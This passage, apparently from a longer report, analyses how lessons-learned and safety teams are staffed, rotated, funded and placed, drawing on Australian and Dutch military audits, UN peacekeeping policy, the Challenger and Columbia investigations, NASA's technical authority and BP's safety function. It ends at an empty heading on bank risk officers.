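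The clearest loss of staff was at the Australian Defence Force Warfare Centre, which evaluated joint operations from 1998 to 2009. The army, navy and air force posted people to the centre and could recall them. The centre was under staffing pressure by 2007 and had dwindled by 2009 because the three services were moving their people to what the audit calls "higher priority positions".

In March 2009 the service chiefs decided to break up the centre and transfer evaluation to the joint operations headquarters from January 2010. In June the centre reported that its staff had searched the headquarters and other parts of the defence organisation for someone to take over their duties and had found no one. They estimated, largely from Canadian experience, that rebuilding the work once it stopped would take about two years. They had prepared this warning for the vice chief of the defence force,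 but it never reached him.

Evaluation then nearly stopped for about a year. The defence department told the auditors that the centre's four evaluators had left at different times during its final year, but accepted that their departure affected the work. The headquarters' new evaluation cell eventually had six people by one of the audit's counts, about as many as the old team. So the reorganisation apparently interrupted the work without saving many posts.

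Even before the interruption, the forces evaluated few of their operations. ANAO counted 117 operations since 1999 and found that by 2009 the forces had evaluated aspects of only five, along with seven major exercises. None of these evaluations assessed progress towards the operation's intended outcomes. Regular evaluation therefore needed a full team, but the existing team was much too small for the number of operations.

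The Australian case fits the Dutch explanation in one respect. When people were scarce, the services chose to leave evaluation short-staffed. The auditors didn't examine their motives, and the choice may have been reasonable. During 2008 up to 12,000 members of the forces were preparing for, on, or recovering from deployment, and some vacancies elsewhere may have been dangerous. The auditors wanted more evaluation but didn't measure how much it would have improved operations.

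### Problems marked as complete

Staff shortages also affect what happens after someone identifies a problem. The Australian forces used a database called ADFAADS to record problems, propose remedies and assign people to carry them out. In the records for 2007 to 2010, ANAO found 3,213 problems with 4,207 proposed remedies. Of these remedies, 2,909 (69%) were marked "completed" and 1,298 (31%) were unresolved, including 909 that had been open for more than a year.

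The true picture was probably worse, because "completed" often meant only that someone had closed the entry. The system accepted any text in the box for action taken, including "no further action". Staff marked some entries as complete because nobody was available to work on them. In 2004 the database's managers had advised colleagues to be "quite pragmatic" about closing old entries, and had suggested giving a lack of resources as the formal explanation. By the time of the audit, the automatic email reminding staff of unfinished items was 99 pages long, and many recipients ignored it.

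On this evidence, none of the 2,909 completed remedies counts as a lesson learned in the strict sense, because the status doesn't show that anyone carried out the remedy and tested it. An organisation that reported the 69% as its success rate would also hide its staff shortage, because entries that nobody had time to handle would help raise the figure. A separate status for "closed without action", with the reason, would let senior managers see the shortage.

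The backlog had other causes besides understaffing. The database was hard to search and ran on a secure network that many army staff couldn't easily reach. Some entries went to people with no authority to fix the problem. The joint headquarters' new cell met a similar obstacle when it identified 38 issues from one year-long deployment. By June 2010 most of the low-priority issues were resolved or moving forward, but there was little progress on the high-priority ones, which tended to be complicated and to need several organisations to cooperate. More lessons-learned staff could have followed up on these issues, but they would have had no authority to order anyone to resolve them.

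The defence department agreed to all five audit recommendations. It said that much had changed in the 16 months since the audit began, and that one of its divisions now coordinated lessons across the services. The figures describe the Australian forces around 2010, not their present state.

#### Where a dual role can work

Dual roles worked better for urgent, local lessons. Deployed Australian soldiers collected these alongside their normal duties, and ANAO considered the army's process for them sound. In one example from the defence department, a commander changed the rules for night missions, special forces in the field were briefed at once, and their headquarters later adjusted the rehearsals for the next deployment. Similarly, when a problem threatened lives in Dutch units, the local chain of command dealt with it directly and bypassed the formal process.

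In such cases the person who notices the problem, or that person's commander, can often fix it the same day, and both benefit. A dual role is much less suitable when a distant headquarters has to fix the problem and the fix will mainly help people on a later deployment. Evidence that quick local lessons work is limited, however, because soldiers rarely write them down and an auditor can't count the lessons that soldiers missed.

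### Best-practices officers in UN missions

According to the United Nations' *Peacekeeping Best Practices* (2007), a report by the Secretary-General, work in peacekeeping missions moves so fast that staff can rarely set aside enough time to document lessons, and frequent staff changes make this harder. The report therefore argues for dedicated best-practices officers, who help colleagues record what they have learned, bring in experience from other missions, and pass recommendations to the mission's leaders and headquarters.

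Peacekeeping staff seem to have needed more guidance. In a 2004 survey, half of the 594 respondents said they had to recreate guidance "all the time" or "very often", and 46% had received no guidance, written or spoken, when they started their job. These self-reports predate the lessons system the UN introduced in 2005, so they are evidence of the problem but not of the officers' effect.

By December 2007 only about a third of operations had a post for a best-practices officer. The United Nations report describes early results as encouraging, but several of the officers had arrived within the previous year, and the Secretary-General was describing his own system to the member states that paid for it. Having a post also does not prove that the officer works on lessons full time. The report makes a good case for dedicated staff but does not measure how often missions diverted them to other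 work.

Thirteen years later, the UN still allowed missions to manage without a full-time officer. Its *Knowledge Management and Organizational Learning* (2020), a mandatory policy for peacekeeping and political missions, lets a mission instead appoint a part-time "focal point", who does the lessons work on top of a core job. The main text tells each mission to budget for an officer or assign a focal point, but a footnote only "strongly" encourages missions without an officer to name one.

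### Protected time as a remedy

The UN policy gives focal points a form of protected time. Their lessons work must appear in their work plan, and their supervisor "shall allow them to set aside time and resources" for it. A focal point can cite this requirement when a supervisor wants the whole week for other tasks. But the policy sets no minimum number of hours, so a supervisor who allows one hour a month could claim to comply.

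Suppose a focal point works 40 hours a week, with 36 for the core job and four for lessons. If the core job grows by a tenth, it takes 39.6 hours. Unless someone protects the time for lessons, it drops from four hours to 24 minutes, a fall of 90%. A full-time lessons-learned officer who took on the same 3.6 extra hours would lose 9% of the week. Ten focal points together have as many hours for lessons as one full-time officer, but in a week when all ten are this busy, they could have four hours left in total.

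Protecting the four hours means someone else must do the extra 3.6 hours of core work, or it must wait. A supervisor who gets no help with that work has a strong reason to ignore the rule. A safety team's weekly guarantee creates the same difficulty, but in a dual role the conflict is within one person's schedule, where senior managers are unlikely to notice it.

A full-time post avoids some of this conflict, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports it for work that is hard to measure. But the evaluators at the Australian Warfare Centre had full-time evaluation jobs, and their services still moved them. Protecting hours does little good if another manager can take the person, so an organisation also needs to protect the post. It could require approval from a senior manager outside the operation for any transfer, and it could refuse to release the holder until a successor arrives.

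Small organisations can't always afford a full-time post. Under the UN policy, whether a mission has a full-time officer depends on its size and structure. This is sensible, since a mission with few staff may not produce enough lessons to occupy someone full time. Another option is to share one full-time officer among several small missions or departments. The Australian army's part-time reservists suggest that an organisation could also use a part-time lessons-learned worker whose other job is elsewhere, so that no operational manager in the organisation competes for the same hours. Neither arrangement is backed by evidence of better results.

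#### Whether managers respect the rule

The UN policy sets out what supervisors should do but doesn't show that they do it, and the Dutch case gives reason to doubt that they do. Dyson and colleagues distinguish "administrative adoption", in which an organisation formally accepts a process, from the stage at which people make it part of their daily work. The Dutch army had a branch, a process and designated roles, but still reached only the first stage. A rule on protected time could easily be formally accepted without becoming part of daily work.

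An organisation can check this fairly easily by stating the number of hours or posts, recording each time a manager reassigns them, and sending the totals to someone who isn't responsible for operational results. The count should include vacant posts and posts whose holder has a second job, because a staff chart shows both as filled or available. To find out whether protected time improves anything, the organisation could introduce it in some departments before others and compare how many remedies pass a test in each. The two military cases and the UN documents contain no such comparison, and support protected time mainly by showing what happens without it.

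If the Dutch explanation is right, protected time alone will have a limited effect. An officer with a guaranteed free day might still spend it on work that leads to promotion, or might collect observations that nobody acts on. Dyson and colleagues recommend having people from different departments work on remedies together, and giving staff a reliable way to raise problems with senior leaders. The University of Greenwich adds that leaders should build learning into career paths. It reports that the Portuguese army is carrying out the project's advice, but gives no results.

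If new promotion rules credit officers for the number of lessons they submit, officers will have a reason to submit trivial ones, and the Australian forces already had more entries than their staff could handle. It would make more sense to reward officers for remedies that someone else has tested, and to give commanders some of the credit when they keep a lessons-learned post filled through a busy deployment.

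## Short postings and lost knowledge

A commander can keep a lessons-learned post filled all year and still have a new officer in it every few months. Armies move people on fixed dates, partly to give officers broad experience and partly to bring them home from deployments. Each new officer starts with only part of what the last one knew.

### What a change of officer costs

Suppose the lessons-learned officer in the helicopter example leaves after the higher headquarters has approved the new form but before the medical branch has retrained the dispatchers. The successor spends the first weeks learning the process and gives old cases little attention. The successor also has only a list of names and doesn't know, as the predecessor did, which medical planner would return a call.

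The remedy has also lost its sponsor. The portal entry describes the new form, but probably not the arguments that persuaded headquarters to approve it. If the medical branch now wants to drop the retraining, the successor will find it hard to object.

Officers can foresee all this, and it affects which cases they open. An officer who opens a complicated case with four months left does the hardest part of the work and leaves any credit to someone else, so it makes more sense to finish small cases.

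The people who carry out remedies also change posts. A British Army officer interviewed for *The Military as a Learning Organisation* said that a good lessons process can make a problem "severe", "immediate" and "personal". It becomes personal when someone's professional reputation will suffer if they fail to act. A medical officer who expects to leave before anyone checks the form faces little risk to their reputation if they do nothing.

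### How often the officer sees the end

If an officer opens cases at a steady rate during a posting of P months, and each remedy takes R months to finish, the officer will still be there at the end only for cases opened in the first P − R months. As a share of all the officer's cases, that is

(P − R) / P

or zero if the posting is no longer than the remedy. The table assumes that a remedy takes 18 months and that a new officer needs two months to learn the job.

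| Length of posting | Cases whose first officer is still there at the close | Average changes of officer during one remedy | Share of the posting spent learning the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0% | 3 | 33% |
| 12 months | 0% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 24 months | 25% | 0.75 | 8% |
| 36 months | 50% | 0.5 | 6% |
| 60 months | 70% | 0.3 | 3% |

Extending a posting from 24 to 36 months doubles the share of cases that the officer sees through, from 25% to 50%. On a 24-month posting, the officer sees through only the cases opened in the first six months, when they know the job least. If newcomers open no cases in their first three months, the share drops to 14% for a 24-month posting and 45% for a 36-month posting.

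In practice, remedies vary in length, and short postings do most harm to the slow ones. If half the remedies take three months and half take 33, the average is still 18, but an officer with a 24-month posting sees 88% of the quick remedies through and none of the slow ones. Overall, the officer sees 44% through, which is better than the 25% in the table, but all the difficult cases lose continuity.

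A remedy also depends on more than one person. It may need the lessons-learned officer, the tasking authority who ordered it and the head of the action body that carries it out. If all three have 24-month postings and move at unrelated times, the chance that they all stay from start to finish is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 1.6%. With 36-month postings, it is 12.5%. If the lessons-learned officer is permanent and the other two have 24-month postings, the chance is only about 6%, so the permanent officer will usually have to persuade at least one newcomer that the remedy is worth finishing.

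These percentages measure continuity, not whether the remedies succeeded. A remedy can outlast its sponsor if the records are good and the successor cares about it, and some remedies fail even when the same officer stays in charge throughout.

### Rotations in Mali, Ukraine and Helmand

Dutch troops in Mali served for six months at a time, while the UN's civilian staff and officials in The Hague planned over several years. One officer told Dyson and colleagues that "military rotation durations are too short and that impedes learning", and that people had to be very quick to see any result from an improvement. Another officer said that reports went into the database, but many people on the next mission of the same type had to "start from scratch". The second officer said some of them assumed that their predecessor had been no good and that they would do better.

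The Dutch habit of passing on experience in person worked while people stayed in the army and trusted one another. One officer's colleague, who had been second-in-command on one rotation and lead planner on a later one, "took all the experience with him" when he left the army. Reconnaissance troops took over after eight special forces rotations, and according to a senior officer, the newcomers were very critical and there was a lot of infighting about how the mission was supposed to work.

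The Dutch officers were describing deployed units in general, not lessons-learned teams. Their remarks are consistent with the arithmetic but don't show that longer rotations would have saved the mission, because special forces and reconnaissance troops might have quarrelled even if they had stayed longer.

In August 2014, a few months after the war in the Donbas region began, Ukraine's armed forces set up a lessons-learned section at the headquarters of the operation there. Its two or three officers rotated every four to eight months, so none could have seen an 18-month remedy through. Dyson and Pashchuk (2022), in *Organisational learning during the Donbas War*, surveyed 54 officers and four civilians and interviewed 17 officers. Of the 51 respondents who had served in the operation, 86% had passed on their combat experience in person, mostly during rotation. Before deploying, 63% had learned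 about the previous contingent's experience in person, and only one respondent had used the lessons-learned database.

That last figure partly reflects timing, because the database opened in October 2017 and respondents had served at various times between 2014 and 2019. The sample was also small, and 41 of the officers came from a single English-language course. Dyson and Pashchuk attribute the system's poor results to several causes, including unfilled posts, untrained staff, rivalry between parts of the armed forces and fear of blame. They don't isolate the effect of short rotations. The system has changed since then, and the Armed Forces of Ukraine (2025) have issued a second edition of their lessons-learned doctrine, drawing on the fighting of 2022–2025.

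British forces fought in Helmand, in southern Afghanistan, from 2006 to 2014. They tried to wage a counterinsurgency, which depends on winning over the population as well as defeating the insurgents, but mostly fought conventionally. *British and American military operations in the Battle of Helmand, 2006–2011* gives short tours as one reason, along with a shortage of resources, commanders' freedom to act on their own initiative, local conditions and the Taliban's large attacks, so tour length was at most part of the explanation. In such campaigns, according to *The Military as a Learning Organisation*, troops on short tours may leave before they have built the relationships with local leaders that good intelligence requires.

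Lessons-learned teams at permanent headquarters have more time. Military members of a lessons review team are typically posted for two to three years, so if each remedy takes 18 months, they would see between a quarter and a half of their remedies completed before they leave. None of these studies measures how much knowledge a team loses when an officer leaves, or compares teams with different posting lengths.

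### Do newcomers bring new ideas?

Some researchers think that turnover helps armies improve. In *Improving in War*, Farrell (2010) developed a theory of how armies adapt and applied it to British brigades in Helmand between 2006 and 2009. He argues that new commanders are more willing to change existing practices because they are less attached to them. He also argues that poor organisational memory helps, which is more awkward for lessons-learned teams. Troops who know less about the old methods experiment more. New ideas often fail at first, and they have more time to develop in a forgetful organisation before it rejects them.

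In *Military Maladaptation*, Harkness and Hunzeker (2015) accept that turnover among senior commanders helps "within limits", and point to similar findings about companies. They tested an extended version of Farrell's theory on a British campaign against insurgents in the Southern Cameroons in 1960–61. All the conditions that should have helped the army adapt were present, including a change of command when one battalion replaced another after nine months. The new commander promptly reorganised the intelligence reports and ordered a plan in case the situation worsened. Even so, the army didn't change its tactics, and by the time it left, the insurgents controlled a good deal of territory.

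The obstacle was political. Officers had known for months what was going wrong. They had too few translators and intelligence staff, and the law forbade troops to fire unless someone fired at them first. They asked for emergency powers and more offensive operations. The War Office and the territory's civilian commissioner advised against this because the territory was about to become independent, and the government decided to wait. The case is weak evidence about whether turnover produces ideas, because the outgoing commander had already identified the main problems and his successor had no authority to solve them.

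The evidence from Helmand is also in dispute. Harkness and Hunzeker object that Farrell developed and tested his theory on the same campaign. Sergio Catignani studied the experience of lower-ranking leaders at the front and concluded that British units had kept concentrating on fighting the enemy, whatever their headquarters reported.

Anthony King, another scholar of the Helmand campaign, is less hopeful about newcomers. According to *The Military as a Learning Organisation*, he thinks they may try to show that they can apply the existing methods better than their predecessors. Pressure to win promotion may explain this. In *The crucible of war*, van der Vorm (2023) reports King's argument that British officers have to demonstrate initiative, decisiveness and offensive action to be promoted. A commander who has one short tour to do so has a good reason to mount another large operation of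 a familiar kind. The Dutch officer's remark about newcomers who assumed they would do better also fits King's view.

King and Farrell may disagree less than they seem to. The Cove, an Australian Army website, summarises Farrell's article as finding that improvement may involve only a more robust use of existing routines. If that summary is right, both men could be describing the same behaviour and disagreeing about how often it makes an army more effective.

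*The Military as a Learning Organisation* proposes a condition that could reconcile them: turnover brings in new ideas only where the organisation already welcomes experiment, especially if it also learns from other organisations. Elsewhere, turnover can make adaptation worse. This is plausible but difficult to test, since anyone can explain a disappointing case by saying that the culture wasn't open enough. The article also rejects the argument that poor memory can help, because soldiers then have to relearn old lessons in the field, sometimes with serious consequences. Dutch forces in Mali failed to use their earlier UN experience, which supports that objection.

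The case for turnover is weaker for lessons-learned teams than for commanders. A new commander can change tactics, whereas a lessons-learned officer mostly turns other people's observations into tested remedies. Even if the team stays the same, it can get new ideas from deployed units, whose members rotate anyway.

Long service can also hinder learning, however. In Ukraine, officers trained in the Soviet era dominated the senior ranks, and many resisted lessons from the Donbas war. Dyson and Pashchuk found exceptions, particularly among older officers who had served in that war or worked with NATO. Recent experience may therefore matter more than length of service.

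### Remedies

#### Permanent posts

A permanent civilian or reservist keeps the contacts and knows the history of each case. *The Military as a Learning Organisation* adds that people who stay develop enough expertise to judge advice from other branches, and that civilians are less influenced by loyalty to a regiment or service. Van der Vorm writes that experience in the British Army travelled mainly through the regiments, which could obstruct learning across the whole army.

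The main drawback of permanent staff is that they lose touch with operations. According to the article, members of a review team should ideally have recent operational experience, which someone who has spent ten years in the same office won't have. Permanent staff may also become attached to one interpretation of past campaigns. A reservist who deploys occasionally avoids some of these problems, and a civilian could spend a month each year with units on exercise, which would take about 8% of their time.

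A team with both permanent and rotating members seems better than a team with only one kind. The permanent member follows each case to its end, and the rotating officers bring knowledge of current operations. But if only the permanent member knows the cases, that person's resignation can do as much damage as several officers rotating out, so the team still needs good records. The article also recommends interviewing officers when they retire and keeping their contact details, which costs little.

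#### Overlapping handovers

If a successor arrives a month before the outgoing officer leaves, the organisation pays two people for one job during that month. This adds about 17% to the staff time for a six-month posting, but only 4% for a 24-month posting and 3% for a 36-month one.

Overlaps between officers may still be worth paying for, because small losses at each handover accumulate quickly. Suppose, using invented figures, that each handover passes on 80% of what the departing officer knows about a case. An 18-month remedy in a post with six-month rotations goes through three handovers, after which 51% remains. If an overlap raises the figure for each handover to 90%, 73% remains.

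Soldiers in Mali and Ukraine already relied on personal handovers, but what they passed on seldom reached the rest of the army. One answer is to have lessons-learned staff present at handovers. Ian Greene, a senior non-commissioned officer in the Australian Army, explains in Grounded Curiosity's *Closing the Short Learning Loop* that a lessons team collects some information when one rotation hands over to the next, but the final report often takes longer and can reflect its author's opinions. Leave can delay interviews with specialists and junior leaders for up to four weeks after their return. By then it can be difficult to get the results to the headquarters preparing the next rotation. Greene proposes that a team interview people immediately on their return, but the article gives no results from trying this.

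A good handover can't make the successor care about a remedy. It would help if the outgoing and incoming officers reviewed the open cases with the people responsible for carrying out the remedies, and agreed a next step and a date for each. The action body would then have made a promise to the new officer as well as the old one.

#### Longer and staggered postings

Longer postings improve continuity without adding staff. But they can harm the officer, who gets a narrower range of experience and may fall behind colleagues who have moved on to lead missions. If the best officers avoid the post for that reason, the team may become less capable despite the better continuity. Longer postings are also much harder to arrange on deployments, since few people could spend three years in a place like Mali.

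An army could instead keep officers on their cases after deployment. An officer might spend six months collecting lessons on the mission and the next 18 months following them up from a headquarters at home. Every 18-month remedy opened during the deployment would then finish while that officer was still responsible for it. Each replacement on the mission would do the same, so the headquarters would need room for three such officers at a time.

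A team can also stagger its members' moves. Suppose two officers have 36-month postings, one arrives every 18 months, and each new case goes to the more recent arrival. That officer always has at least 18 months left, so every case closes with the officer who opened it. If the two shared new cases equally, only half would. With two 24-month postings staggered by a year, giving new cases to the more recent arrival raises the share from 25% to 50%. However, the less experienced officer gets all the new cases and will need the other's help. Staggering takes few resources, but it depends on the personnel department keeping to the dates, and vacancies would quickly upset the pattern.

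#### Credit for remedies that finish later

Promotion rules can discourage long remedies even where they reward learning. With a 24-month posting, three-quarters of an officer's 18-month remedies finish after the officer has left. A promotion board that counts only results achieved during the posting will miss these remedies and favor officers who chose quick cases. The problem was more basic in the Ukrainian forces, where promotion depended on loyalty to the leadership and gave no incentive for learning work.

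A fairer rule would credit both the officer who opened a case and the one who finished it, once the remedy has passed its test. The first would have a reason to start difficult work late in a posting, and the second would have a reason to continue it. The organisation would have to keep records for several years of who did what, and some officers would claim credit for successes they contributed little to. There is no direct evidence yet that such credit works. *The Military as a Learning Organisation* recommends that promotion boards reward experiment and intellectual contribution, but it also lists how promotion prospects and length of service affect people's willingness to share knowledge as a subject for future research.

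## Reporting lines, budgets and the power to stop work

Protected time and longer postings help a team finish its work, but whether anyone acts on the results depends largely on whom the team reports to, who funds it, and what it can halt. The most detailed evidence comes from NASA, which lost two space shuttles seventeen years apart. Investigators examined the position of its safety staff after each loss, and the second investigation found that NASA had carried out only part of the remedy proposed by the first.

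### Absent from the launch decision

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber O-rings should have sealed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission, titled one chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program". After many hours of testimony, its members had noticed that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. The day before the launch, managers at NASA's Marshall centre, which was responsible for the boosters, had held a teleconference with the manufacturer, and nobody thought to invite a safety representative. The team that made the key decisions during the countdown didn't include one either.

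The commission traced this partly to reporting lines. Marshall's head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. At Kennedy, the launch site, most safety offices reported to supervisors whose job was to prepare shuttles for flight. The chief engineer at headquarters was responsible for safety overall and had a staff of 20. One staff member spent 25% of their time on the shuttle's reliability, maintainability and quality, and another spent 10%.

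The safety staff had also missed a warning in their own records. The first nine shuttle flights produced one case of O-ring trouble in this type of joint. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, more than half the missions had at least one case. Spotting trends like this is a standard task for reliability staff. Marshall's head of reliability told the commission that his office had the data but hadn't assembled it in the right way, and that once someone did, "the data just jumps off the page at you". While the number of flights grew, his workforce had been shrinking, apparently because of a belief that a shuttle in routine service needed less checking.

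Reporting lines were only part of what went wrong. In 1983 NASA dropped a rule that required project offices, such as the one for the boosters, to report flight safety problems to the managers of the whole shuttle programme. The director of safety at NASA's Johnson centre submitted the change and later said it was meant to streamline the system. The commission concluded that a working safety programme might have prevented the accident, but it had the benefit of hindsight. Even if a safety engineer had been invited to the teleconference, they would still have needed the trend analysis, which nobody had done.

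The commission recommended a new safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator. The head would also have direct authority over safety work throughout the agency, enough staff, and independence from the programmes. NASA set up the office in July 1986 with its head reporting to the administrator, but didn't give the head direct authority over safety staff at the centres, who still depended on the programmes for funding. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, criticised this arrangement and called for central funding, which NASA didn't introduce.

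### Present but silent

The shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck the wing during launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), each programme by then "bought" safety services from the safety office at a NASA centre, so a programme's budget helped determine how much checking it received. The specialists' livelihoods depended on the people they were checking. A programme manager who was short of money could order less analysis without having to threaten anyone.

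The same shortage of money left the safety offices unable to do detailed analyses of their own. When engineers presented a conclusion, safety staff could either accept it or argue against people who almost always had more information. During Columbia's flight, safety staff took part in the team that assessed the foam strike, the group that evaluated technical problems, and the mission's management team, but they were largely silent in all three. NASA had corrected the absence of safety staff that so surprised the Rogers Commission, but their presence made little difference because they had no independent findings to present.

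The board also found an extreme case of a dual role, in which the chief of the shuttle division in Johnson's safety office was also the shuttle programme's own manager for safety, reliability and quality. At critical points he could represent the centre, the programme and NASA headquarters. Before each launch he organised a safety review on behalf of headquarters, in which he had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. NASA's inspector general had objected to the overlap in 2001. Dual roles in the military cases mainly left people short of time, whereas this one took away the manager's independence, a problem that extra hours would not have solved.

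NASA's headquarters safety office had some formal power to stop a launch, because it signed the certificate that a shuttle was ready to fly. But an official who relies on the programme's own analysis has few grounds for refusing to sign. In 2002 a task force supported by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, suggested that an independent safety body should hold one of three "keys" to this certificate, with NASA and its main contractor holding the others. The board thought the idea imperfect but agreed that an independent body should be able to stop launch preparations or intervene after launch.

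#### The Navy and the Aerospace Corporation

To find out what a better arrangement might look like, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with three organisations that it considered successful:

- Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the US Navy's nuclear propulsion, had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its director serves for at least eight years, and it records the reason for every technical requirement. Senior headquarters staff regularly rotate into field positions.
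- SUBSAFE, the Navy's programme to prevent submarines from flooding, began two months after the loss of the USS Thresher in 1963. Its managers can't relax a safety requirement without approval from both the technical authority and a separate organisation that verifies compliance. It is relatively immune to budget pressure.
- The Aerospace Corporation checks the US Air Force's launches from design to flight and sends a formal letter when it judges a rocket ready. The board reports a failure probability of 2.9% for launches with this check and 14.6% for commercial ones.

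In all three organisations, the people who own the technical requirements are independent of the managers responsible for cost and schedule. This comparison is suggestive, but the board chose the organisations for their good records and didn't look for failures among others with the same structure. The launch figures may also partly reflect differences between military and commercial rockets, or how much was spent on each.

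The board recommended that NASA create an independent technical engineering authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority would be able to grant waivers from technical standards, and it would independently verify that a shuttle was ready for launch. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, which was important because shuttle managers had seen so many foam strikes over 22 years that they treated them as a maintenance problem. The board also recommended giving the headquarters safety office its own resources and direct command of the shuttle's safety staff. The Rogers Commission had asked for much the same in 1986.

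### What NASA built and then changed

*Organizational Structure*, a chapter of NASA's follow-up to the board's report, states that the agency's safety and engineering organisations "lack authority and independence". NASA responded with a new Engineering and Safety Center at Langley in Virginia. NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, promised in an announcement carried by SpaceNews that the centre would have "direct operational influence on any agency mission".

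NASA also created an independent technical authority, but not as a separate department. The chief engineer gave "warrants" to individual experts. Some warrants covered a system, such as the shuttle's orbiter or its propulsion, and others covered a discipline across the agency. Warrant holders set technical requirements in their field and approved any exceptions. They did not report to programme managers, and NASA paid for their work from a central pool. On questions of human safety they had the same standing as a programme manager, and either side could take a disagreement to headquarters.

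In 2006, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, NASA began replacing the short-lived network of warrant holders and moving technical authority into its existing engineering departments. Griffin kept the main principle that a programme manager could not change the technical requirements for safe operation. Before each flight, the technical authority would certify that the requirements were adequate, the programme manager would certify that the programme had met them, and the safety office would certify that the manager had complied.

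According to NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer*, the agency's current description of the system, authority passes from the administrator through the associate administrator to three chiefs responsible for engineering, safety, and health. It then passes to the directors of NASA's centres, who delegate it to selected individuals. Programme managers remain responsible for the safety of their programmes. NASA's *Technical Authority Process* adds that the model separates technical authorities from programmes financially as well as organisationally, the change the General Accounting Office had wanted in 1990.

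NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* presents the system as carrying out the board's recommendation. The system is a weaker version of what the board proposed, because it has three authorities instead of one and all three pass through the centre directors. One advantage of the change is that an engineer in the department doing the work can raise a design problem early, whereas a warrant holder in a separate network might learn of it late. The drawback is that the engineer's colleagues and supervisor may be working on the same project.

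It is hard to tell how well the system works. In 2017 a team began reviewing whether NASA was meeting the Columbia board's intent (NASA, 2018). NASA's *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan* (2018) records that a council of senior managers then ordered no change to the structure, but the agency was judging itself.

In a more recent case, Boeing's Starliner spacecraft had propulsion trouble in 2024 while carrying two astronauts to the space station. After some argument, NASA took the cautious option and brought the spacecraft back without them. But Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) reports that an independent investigation blamed NASA's leadership and culture as well as faulty hardware. NASA classified the flight as the same type of mishap as the loss of the two shuttles. Neither the decision nor the classification shows how much influence the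 technical authorities had.

### BP and the case for a central function

The oil company BP greatly improved its Lima refinery in the 1990s but had a far worse record elsewhere. In March 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. BP then appointed an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine its five American refineries. The Baker Panel's report (2007) concerned "process safety", which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions rather than everyday injuries such as falls. BP had wrongly taken its improving injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable.

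The panel linked this error to the company's structure. BP was decentralised and gave refinery managers a great deal of freedom without clearly defining what it expected of them on process safety. It had many process safety staff at different levels, but no senior process safety leader dedicated to refining. The panel didn't find enough evidence to conclude that BP had deliberately withheld money from safety. It did find that headquarters had overloaded refinery staff with initiatives, so the case supports central control but also shows one of its risks.

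In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded while working on a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico, and 11 people died. That September BP announced a central safety and operational risk function, whose head would report to the chief executive. The function would have its own experts inside the operating units, with the power to audit the units' work and defined rights to intervene in technical activities. A specialist could therefore work beside the drilling engineers without depending on the drilling manager for a promotion.

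The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins has made the general case for such structures, most fully in *Organising for Safety* (2019). He argues that structure creates culture, and that the many companies that respond to an accident by trying to change attitudes should start with structure instead. A group's culture consists largely of what its members habitually do, and they do what the organisation requires and rewards. In a decentralised company, the head of a business unit answers for its profits and also controls the careers of its engineers, so an engineer who wants to delay a job must persuade someone who will lose money by agreeing. If the engineer reports to a senior technical executive instead, the two sides have to settle the dispute at a higher level. When people see such disputes settled in favour of safety, they come to expect it, and their habits change.

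The Columbia board was less confident about this sequence. It said that culture can persist through reorganisations, and NASA's history between 1986 and 2003 supports that view. But Hopkins can fairly reply that NASA's 1986 reorganisation left out most of what he recommends. The safety office reported to the top of the agency, but the specialists at the centres still depended on the programmes. The board itself concluded that restructuring offered NASA a better chance than new policies and procedures.

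A harder objection is that cause may run the other way. Leaders who already care about safety are more likely to create a strong central function and listen to it, while leaders who create one under pressure after a disaster may treat it as a formality. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a review of what past disasters imply for AI, lists high-level safety roles among the things that can improve safety, but also warns against risk management done for its own sake. BP's experience can't settle the question. Large explosions are rare, so a company could go ten years without one under either structure. BP also changed its chief executive and much else after 2010, and there is no comparable company that stayed the same to measure it against.

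### Specialists inside operating units

A serious weakness of central functions is their distance from the work. A specialist who shares an office with designers hears about a new valve while it is still a sketch and easy to change. A reviewer at headquarters may not see it until months later, when changing it means scrapping finished parts. Local specialists also know which procedures people actually follow, and colleagues are more likely to ask them for advice because asking doesn't start a formal review.

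Although the Columbia board wanted more central authority, it found evidence of this weakness at NASA. System safety engineers, who study how the parts of a spacecraft could interact dangerously, worked apart from mainstream engineering and had too little influence to affect design. The board also judged that the shuttle programme had effective safety practices on the shop floor, but that its safety specialists had become too dependent on the programme. At Kennedy, NASA had moved quality staff into the department that processed shuttles, and the board feared that they would grow too familiar with the work to judge it well.

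Naval Reactors partly avoided the choice. It made the engineers who set its technical requirements responsible for safety, rather than a separate office of checkers. Headquarters staff rotated into the field, which kept them familiar with operations. After 2010, BP's safety function similarly placed specialists in the units but had them report outside those units.

These examples suggest that an organisation can decide where specialists sit separately from whom they report to. Specialists in operating units gain knowledge and early access, while a central manager and budget protect their judgement. That protection is lost if the units also control the specialists' careers and budgets. The same distinction applies at AI developers, including OpenAI, which has dispersed its preparedness work among other teams.

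Neither location guarantees that decision-makers will hear a safety team's concerns. After foam struck the space shuttle Columbia, engineers formed the Debris Assessment Team to study the damage. The team had capable leaders and the right expertise, and it worked close to the problem, but its mandate was unclear and it had little direct connection to the mission's managers. Its members wanted photographs of the wing, but the programme decided that it didn't need any. Their first briefing lasted 40 minutes even after they cut it to fit the schedule, and the mission's managers then heard a three-minute version. The accident investigation board considered the lack of a direct connection the most compelling reason for the poor communication. A specialist in an operating unit therefore needs a direct route to whoever makes the final decision, for use when the unit's own managers refuse a request.

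### Risk officers in banks

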